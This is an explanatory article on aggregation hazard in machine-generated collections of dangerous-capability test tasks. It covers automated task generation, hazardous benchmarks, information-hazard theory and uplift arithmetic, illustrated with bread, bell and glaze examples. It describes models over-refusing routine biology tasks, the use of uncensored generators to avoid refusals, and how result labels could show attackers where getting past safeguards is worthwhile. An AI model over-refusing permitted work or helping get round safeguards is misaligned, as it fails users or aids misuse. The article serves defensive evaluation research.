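# Aggregation hazard in large machine-generated collections of dangerous tasks

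## What a machine-generated collection of dangerous tasks contains

Aggregation hazard is the danger a collection poses beyond the sum of the dangers of its individual items. It has become a practical concern in AI safety because AI models can now write thousands of test tasks, and some evaluators want tasks about weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm to find out what a new model can do. A *task* is an instruction to a model, usually with a rule for scoring the reply. The *generator* is the model that writes the tasks, and the *subject* is the model that attempts them. One model can be both. Even if each task is harmless to read alone, anyone who holds a few thousand of them, with labels and results attached, still has to decide how to screen them, where to keep them and whether to publish them.

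### Why evaluators want such tasks

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observe that general-purpose models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, which is why developers test for dangerous ones. The paper lists nine to look for, including exploiting software flaws, acquiring weapons and deceiving people. It recommends that the results inform decisions about whether to continue a training run, whether to release a model and how tightly to guard it.

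A high score on a hard task is not enough to establish how much risk a model adds. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, assesses a model by the risk it adds to the tools an actor already has, a difference evaluators call *uplift*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out misuse that comes from the model. The term also applies to other kinds of help, including a collection of tasks, whose uplift is the increase it causes in an attacker's chance of success. Uplift can differ between written planning and laboratory work. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible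 laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet, and a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to finishing multistage work.

People wrote the first tests of this kind, but evaluators have turned towards machines, partly because models quickly outgrow the tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models rapidly reached the top of all the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk. In *ABC-Bench*, by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), every agent beat the median expert on all three new biology tasks. Experts are also slow and expensive, which is why RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* gives the marking to a model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) needed 14 specialists for 107 tasks. Another worry is that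 people only test for what they think of.

### How one published system works

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) contains the clearest published design for letting a model do the whole job. The design is a loop followed by two further steps.

1. The system keeps an archive, which starts with a few trivial tasks such as repeating a greeting word for word. In each round the generator sees one earlier task in full, with its code, and summaries of some others.
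2. The generator proposes a new task as a short Python program. The program holds the data for two variants, the instruction for the subject and a scoring function. Beside it the generator records a name, a description, the ability under test and an estimate of difficulty from 1 to 5. It has up to five rounds of revision, during which it sees how the subject did and can adjust the difficulty.
3. A filter checks for novelty. It converts a description of the task into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, finds the five nearest neighbours in the archive and asks GPT-4o whether the newcomer is "interestingly new". The description includes whether the subject succeeded, so results already influence which tasks survive.
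4. The subject attempts the task five times, reasoning step by step before each answer.
5. The scoring function passes or fails each answer. It makes an exact check where only one answer is right, and otherwise it calls a GPT-4o judge. The archive logs tasks that the subject solves consistently as capabilities, and consistent failures as failure modes.
6. Clustering software groups the finished tasks by similarity, and each group gets a descriptive name.
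7. The generator reads the groups, scores and answers and writes a report. It picks out surprising successes and failures in every group, explains what the group has in common, and ends with the subject's main strengths and typical mistakes.

With GPT-4o as both generator and subject, 5,000 rounds yielded 1,330 novel tasks in 25 groups. The run cost $450, or about $0.34 for each task kept. Lu and colleagues' figure of about $0.10 a task comes from dividing the total by all 5,000 rounds.

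Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Automatic scoring agreed with human scoring at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 means the automatic judge passes exactly the answers that people pass. The judge passed slightly too many answers, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated very difficult. This matters for hazardous subjects because the hard tasks are the ones evaluators most want to know about.

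The results depended heavily on the choice of generator. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 novel tasks in 46 groups for the same subject, at about 1.5 times the total cost. After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of new proposals still passed the novelty filter. Three shorter runs of 500 rounds, each from a different random start, produced a similar spread of tasks. If that holds at full length, anyone with the same two models could rebuild a rough equivalent of the collection for a few hundred dollars.

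The tasks were general ones, such as logic puzzles, debugging, contract drafting, recipes, poems and invented languages, and none concerned weapons. Lu and colleagues published the code, the evaluation logs and the complete archive for every pairing of models. Their safety section covers preventing accidents when running machine-written code, by using containers with no access to the network or the host's files, and the benefit of finding a model's flaws before release. It does not cover what a hostile reader might learn from an archive. That omission is harmless for riddles and recipes, but the same design can be used for other subjects. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses the task-writing prompt, again for general abilities, and nothing in the prompt limits it to harmless subjects.

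### Collections in hazardous domains

Models have since written large sets of hazardous questions as well, though in the published cases people chose the subject matter first. For *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took hazardous terms from regulations in six scientific fields and had GPT-4o-mini write harmful requests around them. They then tried the requests on three small, weakly guarded models and used the harmful replies to decide which requests to keep. The public set has 3,000 prompts, 500 for each field.

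The collection in a dangerous domain most similar to the Automated Capability Discovery archive is probably the one in *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). It holds 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines and 600 harmless ones that share their vocabulary. For the physical sciences, the team extracted 1,548 controlled substances from regulations. Frontier models listed three technical bottlenecks for each substance, and the pipeline combined substances, bottlenecks and four stages of misuse to produce questions. The full grid has 18,576 combinations, so the released questions are only a selection from it. A parallel track covers computer science, law, economics and other fields without physical materials. Three frontier models then rated the severity of every question on a five-point scale, and the final rating was decided by majority vote. Li and colleagues released the set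 openly. It is comparable in size to WMDP, an expert-written test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 questions, but its scheme also records the bottlenecks that models identified.

The number of items in a collection is a poor guide to its contents. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains about 250,000 test items and 1.5 million training items, drawn from combinations of existing scientific databases, and a substantial share of them cover first aid, safe storage or drug interactions. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has only 30 scenarios, which experts drafted with help from models, and all of them are hazardous. Its answer key consists of 187,695 laboratory measurements from two existing databases. The benchmark adds the links between each harmful aim and the relevant data.

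### Generators that refuse

Most commercial models have training or filters that make them decline dangerous requests. An *unrestricted model* has no such training or filters. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, uses "uncensored" to mean much the same thing.

The argument for an unrestricted generator is that refusals leave gaps in the collection that don't match which topics are dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* compared 61 routine biology tasks, adapted from published work, with 46 tasks whose wording did not reveal their risks. Nearly every model configuration refused the routine tasks more often, apparently because they were full of words such as "pathogen". A generator that refused in the same way would avoid ordinary topics with alarming names and write freely about real dangers in plain language. This evidence is indirect, since those models were answering requests,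 not writing tests. Refusals can also disrupt later steps, such as assessing the material. *QA-LIGN* (2025) used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama as its judge on the grounds that safety-tuned models often decline to assess harmful material, and Li and colleagues had to send questions to human experts when their model raters refused.

Still, generating dangerous tasks does not always require an unrestricted model. GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary commercial model, wrote the new prompts for *SoSBench*, and *SciHazard* relied on frontier models that nobody describes as unrestricted. Asking a dangerous question is less demanding than answering it, and a model that refuses to answer such questions can evidently write many of them. It is less likely to supply a detailed problem with a worked solution and a scoring rule, which a system like Lu and colleagues' needs for every task. An unrestricted generator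 will supply all three, so the answers may end up in the scoring code even if nobody meant to collect them.

### The layers of a finished collection

Such a process gives the holder much material besides the questions themselves. The table lists the layers of this material, using an imaginary collection about baking bread in place of a dangerous one.

| Layer | What it holds | In a collection about bread |
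|---|---|---|
| Task text | The instruction that the subject receives | "Explain why this loaf sank as it cooled" |
| Answers | Correct replies, scoring rules, or data to check against | The likely causes, and how to tell them apart |
| Groupings | Clusters, categories, stages or an order | Mixing, proving, shaping, baking |
| Difficulty ratings | Estimates of how hard or how severe each task is | Mixing 1 out of 5, proving 4 out of 5 |
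| Result labels | A record of which tasks the subject solved and which it failed | Mixing solved every time, proving never |
| Summary report | A prose account of the patterns | "Dependable on recipes, poor at judging when dough is ready" |

A novice baker with only the first layer has some questions to look up. With all six layers, the baker has the same questions but also knows what the stages are, which one causes trouble, which parts to give to this particular model, and where the model's advice will fail.

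Published collections differ widely in which layers they contain. *SoSBench* is mostly task text sorted by field. *SciHazard* adds severity ratings and a scheme of stages and bottlenecks. Answers make up nearly all of *DRYLAB-Bench*. The archive from Automated Capability Discovery has every layer, because the method produces them as it runs.

For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) worked with human experts to divide bacterial weapons development into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, with 1,361 usable questions beneath them. By "tasks" they mean activities that an attacker would have to carry out. They published the categories and elements, which they considered too abstract to add anything to the open literature, but restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it might serve as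 a step-by-step "blueprint". This was an expert judgment, and they report no measurement to support it. A follow-up, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), describes how over 7,000 candidate test items were produced and cut to 1,010, each tied to a place in that structure. Test items may also be kept private for reasons other than fear of misuse. *OmicsBench* (2026) is a harmless set of 97 data-analysis tasks, 94 of which are private so that the test stays useful for future models.

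### The question

Whether a collection is more dangerous than its items has no answer until someone specifies three things: the attacker, the *baseline* (what that attacker could obtain or do without the collection) and the layers that the attacker would get. With those fixed, write U(X) for the uplift from some material X, that is, the attacker's chance of success with X minus the chance without it. For a collection C of tasks t₁ to tₙ, the aggregation hazard is then

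U(C) − (U(t₁) + U(t₂) + … + U(tₙ)).

If every task is harmless alone, the sum in the parentheses is zero, and any uplift from the whole collection counts as aggregation hazard. A reviewer who checks the tasks one at a time will miss all of it. The difference can also be negative even though the collection is plainly dangerous, because when hundreds of tasks give away the same dangerous fact, the sum counts that fact hundreds of times. The holder therefore needs to estimate both U(C) and the difference for each combination of layers that might leave the holder's control.

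## What a collection reveals that single tasks do not

Before estimating the uplift from a collection, the holder needs a list of the ways an attacker could use it. Most writing on the subject borrows its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which matters for machine-written tasks because a wrong answer key may only waste an attacker's time.

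Bostrom sorts these hazards by how the information travels, and a collection can carry all six of his kinds:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. In a collection, answer keys and worked solutions belong here.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details, which a well-prepared reader can work out. One task is enough to convey an idea.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.
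- A *template hazard* comes from offering something to imitate, such as a bad role model. Tasks sorted into the stages of a project could serve as a template for the project.
- A *signalling hazard* comes from what a communication gives away about its sender. If a third of the tasks concern one threat, the holder probably worries about it.
- An *evocation hazard* comes from the manner of presentation, since a vivid account can stir up reactions that dry prose would not. Tasks written as dramatic scenarios run this risk.

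A reviewer who reads the tasks one at a time has a fair chance of noticing a data hazard or an idea hazard, because the harmful text is in one place. Attention, template and signalling hazards can depend on the proportions and arrangement of the tasks, which a reviewer can't see in any single task.

Bostrom catalogues these harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are. He adds that the best response is often to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information can far exceed its harms.

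### Why pointing at public facts can help

Attention hazards matter most for a collection made from public material. Bostrom reasons that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary looking for an effective one faces "a vast search task". A short list of potent methods shortens the search even if every method on it was already in print. He concludes that the better defenders focus on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. Designers of dangerous-capability tests try to focus in the same way.

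After a laboratory assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, news reports spelled out what the work implied. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, writes that specialists in synthetic biology already knew this, since other teams had assembled far larger genomes, but that most people would never have made the connection without the reports. He also objects to encyclopaedia articles that summarise such hazards and cite the technical papers. He argues that each extra citation may seem nearly harmless, but that together they make dangerous details accessible to everyone, and he left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject. He does not show that anyone with bad intentions learned from the coverage.

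*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) includes a review form for research at RAND, on which researchers state whether a project might uncover a new type of hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing hazard. The last category can apply even to a collection made entirely from published facts.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that many harms require several pieces of information, and that one piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown. This rule works for single findings but can mislead someone reviewing a collection, who may approve each task because the other pieces seem to be missing when they are elsewhere in the same collection.

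Someone with one guess at a garden shed's five-digit combination lock, and no information about the code, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Knowing one digit and its position raises the chance to 1 in 10,000, an uplift of 0.00009. The separate uplifts from the five digits add up to 0.00045, but knowing all five together gives an uplift of almost 1, so nearly all of the danger is aggregation hazard.

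Lewis and colleagues also say that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and that it may be a practical skill that nobody has written down. This weakens the worry about collections, because a few thousand tasks that supply all the easy pieces but omit the hard one may barely help an attacker.

### What the choice and arrangement of tasks give away

A collection can help an attacker in at least six ways, four of which work even if the holder has deleted every answer and result.

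*Selection* is the information that a person or model judged a topic worth writing a task about. Suppose a district has 1,000 ponds, ten of which hold trout, and an angler has time to try five. If she chooses at random, she has about a 5% chance of trying at least one trout pond. Then she finds a list of 50 ponds, compiled for a quiz about trout, which includes eight of the ten. If she picks five at random from the list, her chance rises to about 60%, although she has learned nothing about bait or where to stand.

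The gain depends on how much more common trout ponds are on the list than in the district. A list of 900 ponds, nine of them with trout, would leave her chance at 5%, and some machine-generated collections may be closer to that. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), a proposal for testing models on dangerous questions without publishing readable answers, suggests that having many questions dilutes the attention an attacker can give to any one of them. Severity ratings undo this dilution, because the attacker can sort by rating and read the most severe questions first.

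The holder of a collection should find out how its tasks were selected. A novelty filter, like the one in *Automated Capability Discovery*, selects tasks for being new, which has little to do with whether they are dangerous. *SoSBench* selected requests by the replies they drew, so a request's inclusion is some evidence that it draws a harmful reply.

A collection reveals the *ordering* of steps mainly through its groupings. A beginner who wants to develop black-and-white film at home may find separate questions about the developer, the stop bath, the fixer and the final wash. These four steps can go in 24 orders, most of which ruin the film. Group headings numbered from one to four show the correct order, which no single question gives.

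*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a model's protections are adequate, proposes that a set of harmful requests can cover each stage on the path to harm, in the proportions a malicious user would produce. This makes the test more realistic, but a reader could also infer from the proportions which stages give attackers the most trouble.

*Coverage* helps someone who already has a plan see what it is missing. For example, a woman planning to open a café might read a few hundred questions about running one and find a group about drains and grease, which she had not considered. She can notice the gap without seeing any answers. This effect comes from the task text and groupings, and is stronger in a more complete collection. Adding real tasks can therefore strengthen coverage while weakening selection.

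Gaps in the collection can mislead an evaluator, who cannot tell whether a topic is missing because the generator refused to write about it or because it does not matter. An unrestricted generator fills the gaps left by refusals, which helps attackers as well as evaluators.

*Linking* puts two fields side by side. A baker whose dough rises slowly in winter might find that clustering software has grouped her problem with a brewer's question about reviving sluggish yeast. Each question is routine in its own trade, but seeing them together suggests that she could borrow a brewer's method. Intelligence agencies call this general pattern the mosaic effect, in which harmless fragments add up to something sensitive. Most links come from grouping tasks, though a single task can also combine two fields in one sentence, which item review may catch. Links between tasks are much harder to check by hand,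 because 1,000 tasks form 499,500 pairs.

### What results and answers add

*Result labels* show which steps a particular model does reliably. An attacker could use them to divide work between the model and human helpers, and could skip the trial and error that might alert the model's provider. For comparison, suppose a traveller has ten appointments in a language she does not speak. Her translation software handles seven perfectly and garbles three, and she can afford an interpreter for three. If she cannot recognise a bad translation and picks three at random, she has one chance in 120 of picking the right ones. With a record of earlier results, she can choose the right three every time, even though the record contains no vocabulary or grammar.

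Each label applies to only one model. It loses value when the provider withdraws the model or changes its safeguards, but it stays useful much longer if anyone can download the model, since nobody can recall the copies. A label that records a failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to answer a dangerous question or may have been following a safety instruction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that evaluators who know how a company has configured the model may be able to tell which. An archive that records the reason for each failure is more useful scientifically, but it also shows an attacker where getting past the safeguards would be worth the effort.

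Developers already treat such details as sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 brief from an association of AI companies, recommends sharing specific model vulnerabilities only with those who need the information to act, such as the developer or a government agency. It also advises against drawing undue attention to models that are both good at producing harmful information and poorly guarded.

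*Training data* is the one mechanism that needs no human reader. Someone who trains a small model on 2,000 questions about bread, with good answers, will probably get a better baking assistant without reading any of them. The trainer can teach the model to imitate the answers or, if there is a scoring rule, have it attempt each task many times and reinforce the attempts that pass. Task text alone is less useful, although a trainer with an unrestricted model could have that model write the missing answers.

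Bricman compares a set of sensitive questions and answers to an "FAQ" and suggests that a model trained to reach the answers could be a more general and useful tool than the FAQ. The number of dangerous tasks directly affects this hazard, and adding harmless ones offers little protection because the trainer can filter them out. It is uncertain how much a few thousand tasks would add to a model already trained on the open literature.

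### Which attackers gain

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish observe in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the same idea can carry very different risks depending on the audience. Lewis and colleagues distinguish an attacker's ability to act on information from the ability to produce it. Even with perfect knowledge, only a large, state-like organisation could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

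The number and skill of attackers matter too. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the attackers are few and sophisticated, because they know it already or soon will. But if they are many and unskilled, most of them may not be able to discover even an easy insight alone.

The table applies this reasoning to the six mechanisms. Its entries are judgments about the likely size of the gain, which nobody has measured.

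| Mechanism | Layers that carry it | Novice | Trained person from another field | Expert | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Task text, difficulty and severity ratings | Moderate | Large | Small | Small |
| Ordering | Groupings, summary report | Large | Moderate | Small | Small |
| Coverage | Task text, groupings | Small | Large | Moderate | Small |
| Linking | Groupings, task text | Small | Large | Moderate | Moderate |
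| Result labels | Result labels, summary report | Large | Large | Moderate | Small |
| Training data | Answers and scoring rules, task text | Small, unless someone shares the model | Moderate | Moderate | Small |

Someone trained in another field probably gains the most overall. They already have the habits of technical work but lack an overview of the new subject, which a well-organised collection provides. Lewis and colleagues note that information can stand in for other resources, and a good overview saves money and months that would otherwise be spent on approaches that don't work.

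A novice gets directions but often cannot follow them. The result labels may be more useful to a novice, who is least able to spot a model's mistakes. An expert already knows the main stages and gains chiefly from links to other specialties and from not having to test the models. A state can hire people in every field and generate its own collection, but it might learn what its rivals fear from the topics in theirs, which it cannot easily learn from its own.

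Defenders can use the same material, and Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in the way that most favours good actors over bad ones. Withholding it can backfire. In 2013 the discoverers of what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, so fewer groups could develop a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

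### Hazards that come from the testing itself

Some of the danger comes from material that evaluators produce around the tasks. Shevlane and colleagues set out four hazards of testing for dangerous capabilities. The one closest to aggregation is that evaluators may spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development, and the paper names four kinds of material that could have this effect:

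- *Results* can demonstrate that a new offensive technology works. The paper recalls a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.
- *Evaluation datasets* can serve as training material for someone else's model.
- *Elicitation techniques* are the prompts and extra training that bring out a model's full ability. They could help a bad actor do the same with a similar model, especially if finding them took creativity or expert knowledge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share.
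- *Trained models* are models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous in order to study them. Where the method is new enough to count as research, Shevlane and colleagues compare the work to gain-of-function experiments, in which virologists give a virus new abilities.

An inventory of a collection can easily miss the generator and the prompts and settings used on the subject. The prompts and settings are often stored in the same archive as the tasks, so an attacker who copied the archive would get both. The generator may be a dangerous model, particularly if the evaluators trained it to write hazardous tasks, and whoever obtains it can produce more tasks than the holder ever kept.

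The paper's three other hazards do not require an attacker. Sharing results between companies may push a developer that is falling behind to cut corners on safety. Tasks that leak into training data can produce models that pass the test without being any safer, so a leak can leave the holder without a working test even if no attacker sees the tasks. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate cheating of this kind to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Testing can also do harm directly, for example by exposing crowdworkers to distressing material.

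### Whether a question teaches anything without its answer

Much of the case for worrying about task text depends on questions being informative. A reasonable objection is that questions alone may teach little. Reading a list of exam questions, for example, does not make anyone a surgeon. Lewis and colleagues count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available, and a question without its answer may add nothing. Bricman's scheme is based on the same intuition, since it publishes the questions in plain text and protects only the answers.

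A well-made question often contains facts. Anyone who reads "Why does a loaf baked under a lid rise higher?" learns to use a lid. A multiple-choice question also narrows the answer to four or five possibilities.

Bostrom's point about search is that a question can also show what matters. Bricman accepts this, and warns that readable questions may draw attention to particular topics and that conspicuously hidden answers may tempt people to look for them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* cautions that showing harmful requests may be hazardous even when the readers are a team hired to test a model's safeguards, and suggests that a developer might substitute a lower-risk topic. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that evaluators publish one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous specifics such as the name of a virus removed. These precautions come from informed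 people, but without any measurement of what a reader gains.

Which side of the disagreement is right depends on what is holding the attacker back. Good questions can remove much of the difficulty of choosing a method, but they help very little with delicate work by hand, which was the difficulty in the laboratory trial where help from AI models made no significant difference. Capable models make the choice of question more important, because they can answer many questions once somebody knows to ask. But an attacker could also ask the same model which questions matter, in which case the collection may save only a little time.

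## Measuring whether the whole is more dangerous than its parts

To test a collection for aggregation hazard, the holder keeps the attacker, the baseline and the layers the same and varies only which tasks the attacker gets. Let v(S) be the uplift from a set S of tasks from the collection, and v(t) the uplift from a single task t given alone. The set has aggregation hazard when v(S) is larger than the sum of v(t) over all tasks t in S.

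The definition of success has to include a deadline and a budget, because an attacker with unlimited time and attempts may eventually succeed without any help, and then v is close to zero for every set. v also doesn't measure how many people would try or how much harm each success would do.

### When every step is necessary

A beginner casting a bronze bell has to carve a pattern, pack a mould, melt the metal, pour it and finish the casting, and a failure at any step ruins the bell. If she has a 0.3 chance of succeeding at each step, and the steps are independent, her chance of making the bell is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 1 in 400.

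Suppose she reads one task that teaches her enough about moulds to raise her chance of success at that step to 0.6. Her overall chance rises to 0.00486, a gain of 0.00243. A task about any other step would add the same amount, so the five single gains add up to 0.01215. But if she reads all five tasks, her overall chance is 0.6⁵ = 0.07776. That is a gain of 0.07533, about 6.2 times the sum of the single gains.

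This happens because each task doubles the chance she already has. The first adds 0.00243 and the fifth adds 0.03888, sixteen times as much, although the two may look equally harmless. Anyone releasing tasks in batches should therefore compare each batch with everything already released, including other people's tasks.

If each of n steps becomes r times as likely to succeed, the combined gain is (rⁿ − 1) / (n(r − 1)) times the sum of the gains from improving each step alone, whatever the starting probabilities. This ratio is about 102 for ten steps with r = 2. It is only about 1.2 for five steps with a 10% improvement in each, so weak hints for a few steps add little more together than they do separately.

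The ratio does not measure how large the danger is. Suppose that pouring molten bronze is a hands-on skill that text does not teach, so the beginner's chance at that step stays at 0.01. Her chance of making a bell starts at 0.000081. Improving the other four steps raises it to 0.001296, a gain of about 0.0012. The four single gains add up to only 0.000324, so the combined gain is still 3.75 times their sum, but it is 62 times smaller than before. Among 1,000 such beginners, the collection would lead to about one extra bell instead of 75.

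That gain can also grow after the collection is published. If a patient teacher or a better tool later raises the pouring step from 0.01 to 0.3, the same four tasks become worth 0.036, thirty times their earlier value. A holder who publishes because the manual step protects everyone is assuming that the step will stay difficult.

The result also depends on whether the beginner can retry. If she can attempt each step up to five times, her chance of success is about 0.40 without any of the tasks and 0.95 with all five. The gain is now 0.55, much larger than before, but only about 1.5 times the sum of the single gains. Being able to retry makes both the collection and the individual tasks more useful, so reviewers who check tasks one at a time are more likely to notice the danger. Aggregation hazard is greatest relative to the hazard of the individual tasks when each attempt is expensive or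 conspicuous.

### When tasks repeat one another

Two tasks that reveal the same trick for packing a mould each have a v of 0.00243, and their combined v is also 0.00243, so the sum of their separate values overstates the whole. The sum can also overstate the whole when tasks describe different routes to the same goal. If either of two routes is enough and each has a 0.3 chance of working, raising one chance to 0.6 adds 0.21 to the chance of reaching the goal. Raising both adds 0.33, which is less than the 0.42 found by adding the two separate gains.

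Machine-generated collections contain a lot of repetition. For example, a collection might have 100 tasks, twenty for each of the five steps in casting a bell, with all twenty tasks for a step giving the same advice. The gains from the single tasks then add up to 0.243, more than three times the gain from the whole collection. Under a literal reading of the definition, this collection has no aggregation hazard, even though it multiplies the beginner's chance by 32.

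The remedy is to merge tasks that convey the same thing before comparing the whole with its parts. This restores the five-step calculation, in which the whole exceeds the sum of its parts by about 0.063. But merging takes judgment, and a careless or motivated reviewer could merge everything into one item, which would make aggregation hazard zero by definition. Anyone who reports a figure should also report how they divided the collection.

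### When the difficulty is finding what works

A potter has 1,000 old glaze recipes, of which 20 give the blue she wants. If she tests them in random order, she needs on average (1,000 + 1) / (20 + 1), or about 48, trials to find the first one that works. She then receives a list of 40 promising recipes that includes all 20 good ones. If she tests only those, she needs about two trials on average, even though half the recipes on the list don't work.

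If she can do ten firings, the marked list raises her chance of finding the blue from about 18% to over 99.9%, so its v is about 0.82. But by the definition the 40 marked recipes have no aggregation hazard, because their separate values of v add up to far more than 0.82. Any one of them, given to her alone with its mark, has an even chance of working and a v of about 0.40, so the total is about 16. The recipes are substitutes, since she needs only one that works.

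The hazard appears when the *layers* count as the parts. The recipes alone add nothing, because she already has them, and a column of 40 ticks without recipe names is worthless. Together they are worth 0.82. A reviewer who reads every recipe for dangerous content will find nothing new, so the holder should run the calculation across layers as well as across tasks.

Errors increase the number of trials the potter needs. If the list marks 200 recipes to catch the same 20, she needs about ten trials, and if it marks all 1,000, she is back to 48. If a generator mixes 1,000 plausible inventions into the real recipes and none are marked, she needs about 95 trials, more than the 48 she started with.

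Errors do more damage to a chain of steps than to a single step. In the bell example, if a fifth of the advice is wrong and following wrong advice cuts a step's chance of success to 0.1, the average chance per step falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The gain from one task then falls by a third, from 0.00243 to 0.00162, while the gain from all five falls by more than 60%, from 0.075 to 0.029. An unreliable collection therefore loses much of its aggregation hazard before its individual tasks stop being useful.

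*Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper on planting false entries in secure databases, warns that one incorrect detail may lead a user to question the rest of the record and look for the answer another way. An attacker who catches one invented task may have to check all the others. This protects the holder only where checking is slow or expensive, as it is with a kiln. Where attackers can check a claim in seconds, for example by running code, false tasks hinder them very little.

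### What database designers had already worked out

Designers of databases for armed forces and intelligence agencies met the same problem decades earlier. These databases held records at several levels of secrecy, and their users had different clearances. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) examined how hard it is to protect a database from users who infer something new from the answers to a series of questions. During the 1980s Dorothy Denning, Thomas Hinke, Teresa Lunt and others worked on two related problems. In the *inference problem*, a user deduces a secret from data that are not secret. In the *aggregation problem*, a collection needs more protection than any item in it.

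The usual example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole directory is secret. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues insist that an agency should decide what it is trying to hide before it writes a rule about the directory. It might want to hide the total number of staff, the size of one department or the identity of people with special skills.

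Denning divided aggregation problems into two classes. In *data association*, a link between different pieces of data is sensitive, such as the link between an employee's name and salary. In *cardinal aggregation*, Hinke's term, the accumulation of many records of one kind is sensitive, as in the directory.

Lunt's argument about data association is directly relevant to task collections. Ashby and colleagues credit Denning and Lunt (1989), in *Aggregation and Inference*, with observing that if only the link between two pieces of data is secret, a database can protect the link and leave the data open. Lunt set out the design in a paper with Thomas Garvey and Mark Stickel in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, edited by Burns (1993). One table lists employees, a second lists salaries, and a third records which salary belongs to whom. Only the third table is secret, so people who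 need the staff list or the salary figures can still use them.

Lunt (1990) expresses the same idea in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, her summary of a 1989 workshop. She writes that the number 17.3 is not secret by itself, but may become secret once a table links it to the yield of a particular weapon. The participants had all tried to design a secure database for the same imaginary organisation, and found they had to know what made an item secret before they could protect it.

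The potter's list is a case of data association, and Lunt's remedy suits it. The recipes and the marks would be stored separately, with the key that links them locked away. Result labels in a task collection are linked to their tasks in the same way. A reader can learn little from the labels without the tasks, and most people who need the tasks don't need the labels.

Her remedy can fail if the attacker can restore the link using knowledge from outside the database. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel add employees' start dates to the table of salaries, where they look harmless. But colleagues often know when someone joined, and if few people started that day, they can use the date to find that person's salary. Moving the start date to the table of employees solves this problem. Inspecting the database alone would not have revealed the problem, because the database doesn't record that colleagues know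 each other's start dates.

The order of records can also reveal links between them. Yazun Al-Eifan and T. Y. Lin, in the volume that Burns edited, quote Lunt's warning that sorting the employee and salary records in the same order would compromise the association between them. They propose shuffling, and give the example of a sentence about where to find essential information on a secret weapon, which reveals very little when its words are put in alphabetical order.

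Shuffling protects a task collection less than it protects a list of salaries, which carry no trace of their owners' names, because each task's text shows roughly where it belongs. A question about cooling a loaf clearly comes after one about mixing dough, and a language model could sort a few thousand such questions with little compute. An attacker can also partly rebuild the result labels by running the tasks on the same model, provided the public can use it in the same configuration. Separate storage is therefore most useful for labels from unreleased models or from tests with the safeguards switched off.

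Cardinal aggregation is harder, and Ashby and colleagues know of no general solution. They report that some researchers, including Catherine Meadows of the US Naval Research Laboratory, thought rules of this kind were fundamentally unsound. Ashby and colleagues give the example of an Army troop list in which each unit's entry is unclassified but the full list is secret. One problem is that it is difficult to get anyone to say how many entries a person may combine before the result becomes secret. Hiding the combat units may not help, since the list of communications units might let a reader estimate the army's strength.

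Some agencies have nonetheless classified collections by the number of records they contain. At the 1991 workshop from which the Burns volume comes, Victoria Ashby described Army systems in which more than five records together were secret and fewer were unclassified. Some participants objected that the real secret was whatever a reader could infer from the records. The same objection applies to a rule that nobody may hold more than, say, 100 tasks, because ten particular tasks could be more dangerous than 500 chosen at random.

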